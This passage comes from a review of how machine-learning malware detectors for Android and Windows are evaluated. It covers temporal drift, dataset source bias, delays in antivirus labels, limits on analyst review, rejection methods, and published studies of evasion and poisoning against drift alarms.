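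| Rejection | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling just 1% of the apps brings almost half the benefit of labelling all of them. This agrees with the TREC Spam Track, where Sculley and Wachman's filter needed only a small fraction of the labels. The saving matters more for malware because an analyst can't judge an app at a glance. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps would take 25 days spread over four years, while labelling all of them for full retraining would take almost seven years of daily work.

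Rejection looks worse than active learning, even though the table overstates its performance. *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), which describes the TESSERACT software, leaves rejected apps out of the score, so Drebin's 0.54 applies only to the 85% of apps it classified. Someone would still have to inspect the rest, which would take about a year at 80 a day. In the original two-year test, a simpler form of rejection raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 but lowered MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.28, so a detector's confidence is not always a good guide to which apps it misclassifies.

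All the gains from retraining are best-case figures, because the experiments supply correct labels every month, while antivirus verdicts on a new app can take about a year to settle.

### Two collections that obey the same rules

TESSERACT's constraints became common practice, but following them doesn't guarantee comparable results. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on data from 2014 to 2018 in two published collections, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both collections satisfied all three constraints. Transcendent matches the extended study's collection in size, period and number of malicious apps.

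Each detector was trained on one year's apps and tested on the next year's, for four pairs of years. The table gives the average AUT, with the standard deviation over the four tests in brackets. MalScan uses the structure of an app's function calls. RAMDA is a neural network that uses sensitive functions and permissions. HCC, the newest of the three, also learns from the names of malware families.

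| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin | 0.86 (0.04) | 0.70 (0.06) |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 (0.03) | 0.68 (0.11) |
| MalScan | 0.72 (0.09) | 0.56 (0.16) |
| RAMDA | 0.73 (0.09) | 0.57 (0.11) |
| HCC | 0.90 (0.02) | 0.71 (0.07) |

Each of the five detectors scores 0.16 to 0.21 higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. Drebin, the oldest, scores higher on APIGraph than the newest does on Transcendent, so anyone comparing published scores across the two collections would wrongly conclude that Drebin is the better detector.

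The clearest cause that Chow and colleagues identify is where the apps came from. Practically all of APIGraph's benign apps had been on Google Play, but 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive, and only 10% had been on Google Play. To test the effect of such a mixture, Chow and colleagues trained detectors on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. Drebin's F1 was 0.90 on a test set with the same mixture, but fell to 0.08 when the benign apps came from other markets and the malware from Google Play. Flagging every app would have scored higher, so Drebin had mostly learned to recognise the market. Ling-Spam and Enron-Spam had the same weakness, because their ham and spam came from different places.

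Even when the malicious and benign apps came from the same source, a detector trained on one kind of market did badly on another. Drebin, trained on Google Play apps, scored 0.78 on Google Play and 0.27 on other markets. Chow and colleagues recommend taking both classes from the same market and reporting results for each market separately.

The number of antivirus detections required to label an app malware also affects the mix of sources in a dataset. APIGraph required 15 detections and Transcendent required 4. Requiring 15 hardly changed which malware families appeared, but it favoured some sources, including VirusShare, and kept only 14% of AndroZoo's malware, compared with 44% when requiring 4. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 4, though this still excludes apps with one to three detections.

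The dates in both collections are also doubtful. Transcendent dates each app by its build date, as TESSERACT did, and APIGraph by its first submission to VirusTotal. Pendlebury and colleagues found that the build dates of 25,000 apps always matched VirusTotal's dates. But Chow and colleagues found that people usually submit apps to VirusTotal soon after they are built, so the match doesn't show when an app reached users. AndroZoo also kept adding apps with old build dates for years, so a sample drawn in 2025 for the years 2014 to 2018 contained different malware families from one drawn by the same rules at the time.

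Transcendent's apps were redated by when AndroZoo had collected them, and five detectors were trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from the next two years. All five got noticeably worse during 2017 and early 2018, whereas their scores had stayed stable when apps were dated by build. Collection dates can be later than publication dates, however. AndroZoo typically collects a Google Play app within five days of publication, but only about half of Transcendent's malware had been on Google Play, and the delay for other markets may be longer. The recommended remedy is to use the market's own publication date wherever it exists.

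Chow and colleagues call the effect of the chosen years on results "temporal luck". On Transcendent, Drebin beat DeepDrebin by 0.79 to 0.52 when they trained on 2016 and tested on 2017. On the split one year later, DeepDrebin won by 0.82 to 0.64. Either detector could therefore have looked better in a paper that reported only one of these tests. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the average AUT over several successive splits together with its standard deviation, as in the table above. Four splits are still few, though. On Transcendent, HCC, Drebin and DeepDrebin average 0.71, 0.70 and 0.68, and differences that small mean little when each detector's scores vary by 0.06 to 0.11 from year to year.

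Finally, both collections may be too small. A standard formula for sampling error, applied to each month separately, gives a minimum of about 650 malicious apps a month. APIGraph averages 373 and Transcendent 439.

These experiments show how much such choices can change a score, but not how much each choice contributed to the gap between the two collections. Chow and colleagues could not redate APIGraph properly, and hardware faults had taken VirusShare offline. The paper's 2026 version, *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues), also names five factors behind the discrepancies.

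They then followed their own recommendations and built a new collection of 159,839 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, which includes publication dates and is 10% malware. Four of the five detectors scored lower on it than on either older collection, and the fifth, MalScan, scored about the same as on Transcendent. HCC had the best average AUT, 0.59, followed by MalScan with 0.57 and Drebin with 0.53. That order is uncertain because there were only two pairs of years, and HCC scored highest in the first test and MalScan in the second.

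### Longer records, and a detector that reads only names

Newer collections cover more years. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and includes 1,380 malware families. About 37% of its apps are malware, so following TESSERACT's third constraint means leaving out much of the malware. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection with several types of features for each app. Detection got clearly worse over time, but combining the feature types worked better than the best single type, even across long gaps. The types also agreed less as the apps got newer. A drop in agreement might serve as a warning of drift, since it can be measured without labels.

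In one of the new studies, Tegegn and Rubin tested six detectors on Google Play apps from 2011 to 2023, after removing different versions of the same app. They trained each detector on two years of apps and tested it on the next two. With equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, the detectors' average F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5%, depending on the years. When only 10% of the test apps were malicious, F1 fell by 19.7% on average. The detectors also tended to fail on the same apps, which suggests that the choice of apps mattered more than the choice of detector.

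They then built a deliberately naive detector that used only package names, the labels developers give to the folders that hold their code, such as "App.OrderBuzz". These names don't describe what the code does, yet the detector came within about 5% of the average F1 of Drebin, the best of the six, and beat all six on one split. This shows that a high F1, even on carefully cleaned data, is weak evidence that a detector recognises malicious behaviour. Package names may work because related malicious apps reuse the same code, so the result doesn't prove that Drebin relies on equally superficial clues.

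Tegegn and Rubin also show that taking malware and benign apps from different sources can hide drift. When both came from Google Play, the average detection rate fell from 80.3% in the first test year to 67.4% in the second. When the malware came from VirusShare instead, the rate fell only from 86.0% to 83.8%. In that dataset, size alone separated the classes fairly well, because the malware averaged 7.3 megabytes and the benign apps 17.5. A difference of this kind remains useful for detection when new malware families appear.

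The newest studies still disagree. In their last split, Tegegn and Rubin trained detectors on apps from 2020 and 2021 and tested them on apps from 2022 and 2023. Their average error rates imply an F1 of about 0.85 with 10% malware. In Chow and colleagues' collection, which also comes only from Google Play, no detector trained on 2022 apps had an AUT above 0.65 on 2023 apps, and Drebin's was 0.49. The two teams used almost the same antivirus threshold. But Tegegn and Rubin trained on two years instead of one, removed repeated versions, and dated apps by when their code was built, which they consider more reliable than VirusTotal's dates. Any of these choices might explain part of the difference, but nobody has yet tested which does.

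Papers also continue to report high scores on balanced data. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* reports accuracies above 98% for rebuilt versions of earlier detectors on 124,000 apps, half of them malware. If such a detector misclassified 2% of each class, about one in six of its alarms would be false when 10% of apps were malware, and about two in three when 1% were.

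### How common the mistakes were, and who had seen them before

These mistakes also occur in security research outside Android. In 2022, Arp and colleagues published *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, a survey that checked papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Several correspond to problems described in TESSERACT, including unrepresentative samples, training on information that would not have been available, and reliance on clues unrelated to the security problem. Arp had led the development of Drebin, and three of the survey's other authors had worked on TESSERACT, so the survey partly continues that work and is not independent confirmation of it.

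Tegegn and Rubin reviewed 158 papers on Android detectors published up to early 2025, counting research habits rather than Arp's ten pitfalls. The most popular source of malware, used in 37% of the papers, was still the 2014 Drebin study's set of 5,560 apps, which is known to contain duplicates. Only 60% of the papers included an experimental comparison with an existing detector. Another 5% compared their scores with those reported in other papers, a comparison that the APIGraph and Transcendent results show to be nearly meaningless.

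Malware researchers seem to have rediscovered most of the spam field's lessons. In their discussion of earlier work, Kan and colleagues credit the rule about training only on past data to malware papers from 2015 and 2016. They don't mention Cormack and Lynam's replay of Mr X's mail or the TREC Spam Track, which had tested filters on messages in order of arrival since 2005. The 17 references in Pendlebury and colleagues' description of the software include no work on spam, and neither does Chow and colleagues' review of related research. These missing citations show that the researchers weren't building on the spam work, though they may have read it.

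The exception is Fawcett's 2003 paper, which Kan and colleagues cite. They say that one of its challenges resembles their problem with class proportions, but that Fawcett offered no solution. That is a little unfair, since he had asked researchers to report results over a range of proportions and costs. Estimates of the proportion of Android apps that are malware run from under 1% to almost 19%, so results over a range would be more informative than a score at exactly 10%.

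## Windows malware detectors: late labels, human reviewers and drift alarms

In the Android experiments, retraining worked well partly because every app had a correct label within a month. Mail users can label spam at least that fast, since most people recognise it at sight. Computer users seldom recognise malware, because a program that steals passwords can look like an ordinary game. Developers of Windows detectors therefore get most of their labels from antivirus products, which often take weeks to recognise a new threat. A detector that is retrained on those labels in the meantime learns to classify some malware as harmless.

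### Training once and testing once

Researchers often train a detector once on a fixed collection and test it once on another part of the same collection. Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues criticised this "one-shot" approach in *Approaches to adversarial drift* (2013), and Baqazi summarises their case in course slides of the same title. It fails because attackers keep releasing new malware, so the programs a detector has to classify next month come from a different population. Kantchelian and colleagues wanted a series of models instead, each retrained on the programs that had appeared so far.

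Researchers used a collection of programs with known dates of appearance to show the problem with tests that ignore time. In one experiment, they split the collection at mid-April into two periods, each with 60,000 malicious programs, and trained support vector machines with false positive rates below 1%. They concluded that tests must follow chronological order and avoid random cross-validation.

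They also proposed two changes to the detectors. The first, isolation, means training a separate classifier for each malware family and combining the verdicts. Each classifier can learn to tell its family either from everything else or only from benign programs. In the second case, a flood of new samples from one family doesn't affect the training data for the other families, so only one classifier has to change. This should also limit poisoning, because samples planted in one family cannot corrupt the other classifiers. But the false positives add up. If 100 family classifiers each wrongly flag a different 0.01% of benign programs, the combined detector wrongly flags 1%.

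The other proposal, responsiveness, is that the detector should correctly classify any important program an analyst has labelled. Ordinary learning methods don't guarantee this, because they allow some training errors to avoid learning wrong labels. The best spam filter trained on volunteers' votes did the same. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore added a blacklist and a whitelist that override the classifier's output on known programs. An attacker who changes a program enough to escape the blacklist still has to get it past the classifier.

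The experiments Baqazi describes measured drift. They support the case against one-shot testing, but don't show how much detection would improve with isolation or responsiveness.

### Antivirus labels that change

Some of the same researchers then studied how to test and retrain detectors when labels are late. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) cites an industry report in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. Labels may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a threat appears, according to *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020). Antivirus products often give a new program a generic label first and replace it once they have a specific signature.

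Miller and colleagues used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, a random sample of about 1% of all submissions. They kept the results of 32 antivirus products that took part in nearly every scan. Of the programs scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. Antivirus companies evidently prefer missing malware to raising false alarms. A "malicious" verdict on a new program is therefore fairly reliable, but a "benign" verdict may only mean that nobody has recognised the program as malware yet.

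To obtain final labels, the researchers had VirusTotal rescan every program that had fewer than ten detections. The rescans took place in February and March 2015, at least eight months after each program first appeared. The researchers counted a program as malware if at least four products detected it. These labels are much better than the first ones, but malware that fewer than four products detected on the rescan is still labeled benign.

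The detector was a simple logistic regression model. Its inputs were features of the program file, such as its digital signature and the libraries it uses, and records of what the program did when run in an isolated environment. Starting with a year of training data, Miller and colleagues trained a new model every week for 18 months and tested each one on the following week's submissions.

### Training only on labels known at the time

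A test like this can respect the order in which programs arrived and still use information from the future. If a program first appeared in March but antivirus products only recognised it in June, a model trained in April should not learn that it is malware. Miller and colleagues therefore required training to use only the labels that existed at the time, and they compared three kinds of test.

| Training data | Malware detected at 0.5% false positives | At 1% false positives |
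| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split, final labels | 92% | 92% |
| Earlier programs only, final labels | 91% | 92% |
| Earlier programs only, labels known at the time | 72% | 76% |

Putting the programs in time order hardly changed the detection rate, while using the labels known at the time reduced it by 19 percentage points at the lower false positive rate. In TESSERACT, time order mattered a great deal, probably because its Android detectors ran for up to two years without an update, while Miller and colleagues' detector was never more than a week old. With final labels, their detector could learn about each new attack a week after it began, which no real detector can do if antivirus products don't yet detect the attack. The more often a detector retrains, the more its measured performance depends on whether the test reproduces the delay in labels.

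The 72% may be somewhat too low. VirusTotal scanned a program only when someone submitted it, so a label could stay out of date after the products had begun to detect the program. To estimate how much regular rescanning might help, Miller and colleagues revealed each final label a fixed time after the program first appeared. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection rose from 76% to 80% with a four-week delay and to 84% with a one-week delay. These figures are upper limits, because products often need longer than these delays to detect a program. The one-week delay recovered only half of the 16 points lost.

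Most of the wrong labels are on new malware, which the detector most needs to learn about. These errors are unintentional, but they have much the same effect as the false "not spam" votes that spammers submit to webmail providers.

### What a few expert reviews a day can do

Miller and colleagues then asked how much a small team of analysts could improve the training labels. Their system sends analysts only programs that the antivirus products label harmless, because the products' detections are already reliable. If the current model scores such a program above a high threshold, the system labels it malicious without review. It sends the highest-scoring programs below the threshold to the analysts, up to a daily limit, and labels the rest benign.

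Uncertainty sampling, a more common strategy, selects for review the programs that are hardest to classify. It suits cases where unreviewed items have no label. In this system, unreviewed programs count as benign, so a review changes a label only when the analyst finds malware, and reviewing the most suspicious programs is more useful. With 80 reviews a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the full system detected 17 percentage points more malware than one that used uncertainty sampling.

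At a false positive rate of 0.5%, ten reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 77%. Eighty a day raised it to 89%, close to the 91% reached when everything had its final label. The gain per daily review fell from about half a percentage point for the first ten to less than a fifth of a point for the next 70. Retraining more often than every two weeks helped little.

These numbers of reviews are small, but so was the collection, which contained about 1,200 new programs a day. Eighty reviews therefore covered one in 15. An antivirus company that receives 300,000 programs a day, the volume Miller and colleagues cite for McAfee, would need 20,000 reviews to cover the same share. Miller and colleagues suggest training on a random subset instead. Later papers cite them for the estimate of 80 labels a day that Kan and colleagues used. But 80 was a budget they simulated, close to the point where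 more reviews stopped helping, not a measurement of how many reviews companies can do.

The analysts were simulated as well. A "review" revealed the final label, so the simulated analyst knew on the first day what antivirus companies would conclude months later. Miller and colleagues also tried less accurate analysts, who recognised 90% of malware and mistook 5% of benign programs for malware. Detection was then 82% instead of 89%. These mistakes were random, but real analysts would probably all make mistakes on the same well-disguised programs. Spam researchers have disagreed about whether such shared errors do more harm than random ones.

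The most useful results are for programs that no antivirus product detected when they first appeared. Of these, 6,873 later turned out to be malware and 61,213 did not. With 80 reviews a day and a threshold that gave 1% false positives overall, the detector caught 44% of the malware and flagged 2.0% of the benign programs, so about 3,000 of its 4,200 alarms (71%) were correct. The false positive rate was twice the overall rate because the overall test included repeat submissions of programs the detector had already learned from. At the stricter threshold, which gave 0.1% false positives overall, the detector caught 32% of the malware and 95% of its alarms were correct.

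### An early alarm that needed no labels

Analysts could save more time if a detector automatically flagged when it had become outdated. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues had tried this in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009), training five classifiers to recognise spam blogs, which people create to push other sites up in search results. Each classifier used different evidence, such as the text, the links or the formatting codes. A spammer who changed one of these would probably affect only one classifier, so the classifiers would start to disagree. That disagreement can be measured without knowing which blogs are spam.

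The classifiers learned from 1,400 blogs collected in 2005 and then processed 1,500 from 2006. After every 100 blogs, the program checked how often each pair of classifiers agreed. For example, the classifiers for text and formatting codes had agreed on 76% of the 2005 blogs but only 69.5% of the 2006 blogs. If a pair's agreement fell below 95% of its original level, the program retrained one or both classifiers, using the majority vote as the label for each blog.

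Without retraining, the five classifiers together were 93% accurate. Retraining only the classifier with the most disagreements raised this to 94.9% and took an average of 6.8 retrainings. Retraining every classifier every time took 65 retrainings and reached 95.1%, or 96.4% with correct labels. The alarm saved most of the computation, although the total gain was only about 30 more correctly classified blogs.

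The experiment provides little evidence about gradual drift, because the 2006 blogs arrived in random order. They also came from a different source than the 2005 blogs, so the drop in agreement may be due to the source rather than the year. Chinavle and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness, which is that classifiers can agree and all be wrong. If most of the classifiers miss a new kind of spam, agreement stays high, and any retraining leads the rest to make the same mistake.

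### Detectors that abstain

Transcend, a system published in 2017, checks individual programs instead of whole batches. If a program looks too unlike the ones that the detector learned from, Transcend rejects the detector's verdict and puts the program aside for further analysis. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, explain why this works and describe a faster version called Transcendent. The method has four steps:

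1. The detector classifies the new program as malicious or benign.
2. A nonconformity measure gives the program a score for how unusual it is in that class. For a linear support vector machine, the score is higher the closer the program lies to the boundary between the classes.
3. The system compares this score with the scores of known programs in the same class and calculates a p-value:

$$p=\frac{\text{known programs in the class that are at least as unusual}}{\text{all known programs in the class}}$$

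4. If $p$ is below the threshold for that class, the system rejects the verdict.

For example, suppose the detector labels a new program benign, but only 20 of 1,000 known benign programs lie at least as close to the boundary. Then $p$ is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the system would put the program aside despite the benign label.

To choose the thresholds, the system first calculates p-values for training programs temporarily held out. Ideally, correct verdicts have high p-values and wrong ones have low p-values, so that a threshold can separate them. One simple choice is the value that a quarter of the correct verdicts fall below, but this rejects those verdicts even before any drift. Barbero and colleagues prefer to search for thresholds that give the best results on the accepted programs while limiting the number of rejections. Without such a limit, a detector could score almost perfectly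 by classifying only a few easy programs.

Rejecting more programs, or setting them aside for human review, lowers a detector's error rate on the rest but gives analysts more work. Suppose a detector misclassifies 400 of 10,000 programs. A low threshold rejects 500 programs, including 200 misclassified ones, so the error rate on the remaining 9,500 falls from 4% to 2.1%. A higher threshold rejects 1,500, including 300 misclassified ones, and the error rate falls to 1.2%. The first 500 rejections avoid one error for every 2.5 programs set aside, but the next 1,000 avoid only one for every ten. At 80 reviews a day, analysts would need about six days to review 500 programs and 19 to review 1,500. In Kan and colleagues' Android test, rejection improved Drebin's score only slightly.

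The original Transcend was too slow for large collections because it held out one training program at a time and trained a new classifier for each. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Holding out programs in groups reduced that time to between 11.5 and 46.1 hours, depending on the version.

Barbero and colleagues also found that the 2017 Android test had been too easy. Its designers had simulated drift by training on one published collection and testing on another, so the malware changed suddenly. By one measure, the features differed more than three times as much as in Barbero and colleagues' own data, which covered 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. An alarm that detects a switch between collections may still miss gradual changes in malware. The new test follows TESSERACT's constraints, and Transcendent did better on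 it than the other rejection methods.

Methods of this kind can't catch a new malware family that has the same features as ordinary programs. It doesn't look unusual, so the detector accepts it as benign with a high p-value.

### Attacking the alarm

An attacker who knows that analysts inspect unusual programs has to fool both the detector and the alarm. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested whether an attacker could do this against Transcendent and another alarm, CADE. CADE compresses each program's features into a few numbers and measures how far the result lies from the centre of each known class. In most of the experiments, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual programs in a month, which was about 8% of all programs in the Windows data. The simulated attacker knew only a tenth of the original training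 data.

Attacks could get past both defences, but changes that helped malware evade the detector sometimes made it less likely to evade the alarm. Altering malware more strongly eventually made attacks on CADE less successful, because the altered programs no longer resembled anything in the training data. Strong changes could work better against Transcendent, because its measure of unusualness depends on distance from the decision boundary, and a very strange program can seem typical if it lies far enough on the benign side.

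Poisoning had a similar limit. The attacker added harmless programs containing a hidden pattern to the training data and later put the same pattern in malware. The added programs were correctly labeled, so checking labels would not expose them. But adding more of them sometimes weakened the attack, because CADE learned to tell them apart from other harmless programs.

Other alarms track changes in the detector's scores as a whole. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) altered the features of Windows malware and compared the scores before and after. Very small changes barely shifted the scores, but the detector missed only 3.1% of the altered malware, and it would probably have missed some of that anyway. Larger changes made it miss 72% and clearly shifted the scores. When they also required the altered malware to stay similar to the original,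 the detector missed 53% and the shift was about a quarter smaller.

Acharya and Zhang's comparison included only malware, all of it altered. In real use, an alarm has to monitor a mixture of programs that aren't labeled as malicious or harmless. If altered malware made up 1% of them, its effect on the overall scores would be far smaller, and the alarm might not go off. On the other hand, the attacker in their test knew the detector completely and changed lists of features rather than working programs, which exaggerates what a real attacker could do.

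### How quickly current Windows detectors age

The largest recent benchmark suggests that Windows detectors lose accuracy slowly over a few months. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. About nine tenths are Windows programs, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDF files. Half the files in the training and test sets are malicious. A standard detector built from many small decision trees was trained on files from the first 52 weeks and tested on files from the next 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

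Joyce and colleagues conclude that the detector resists several weeks of drift. But they report one score for all 12 weeks, so a gradual decline within that period would not show. *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, an older study presented at the Black Hat security conference, suggests why the decline might be slow. It found that individual malware families changed very little, and that most drift came from familiar samples disappearing rather than new ones arriving. The loss of familiar samples can lower a detector's score even if attackers invent nothing. If a detector catches 99% of familiar malware and 60% of new malware, and a tenth of all malware is new, it catches 95% overall. If half of the familiar malware then disappears, it catches only 92% of what is left.

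The benchmark is also easier than real use in two ways. Joyce and colleagues discarded files that only one to four antivirus products detected, and they rescanned every apparently benign file at least 30 days after it appeared. The rescans of files from the last month of training took place after the test period had begun, so the detector learned from labels that would not have been available when testing started. This breaks Miller and colleagues' rule, but the effect is probably smaller than in their study because only the most recent training data is involved.

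Joyce and colleagues also tested two kinds of difficult malware. One set contains 2,709 files from 75 families that are absent from the training data. They report that detection clearly got worse on these families, because a score that averages precision over all thresholds fell from 0.997 to 0.899. That drop doesn't show that the new families were harder to detect, because precision also falls when malware is rarer. They mixed these files with 303,000 benign ones, so malware made up 0.9% of this test instead of 50%. At the threshold that gives 1% false positives, even ordinary malware at 0.9% prevalence would give a precision of only 46%.

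The evidence is stronger for a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. AUC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, fell from 0.9969 on the ordinary test to 0.9542 on this set. This means the detector ranked a benign file above a malicious one in 458 of 10,000 pairs, compared with 31 in the ordinary test. (Elsewhere the paper gives an AUC that corresponds to 51.) The files are hard to detect mostly because of how they are built rather than their age, since many date from the same weeks as the training data. A detector could therefore score well for months on ordinary malware while missing many of these files from the start.
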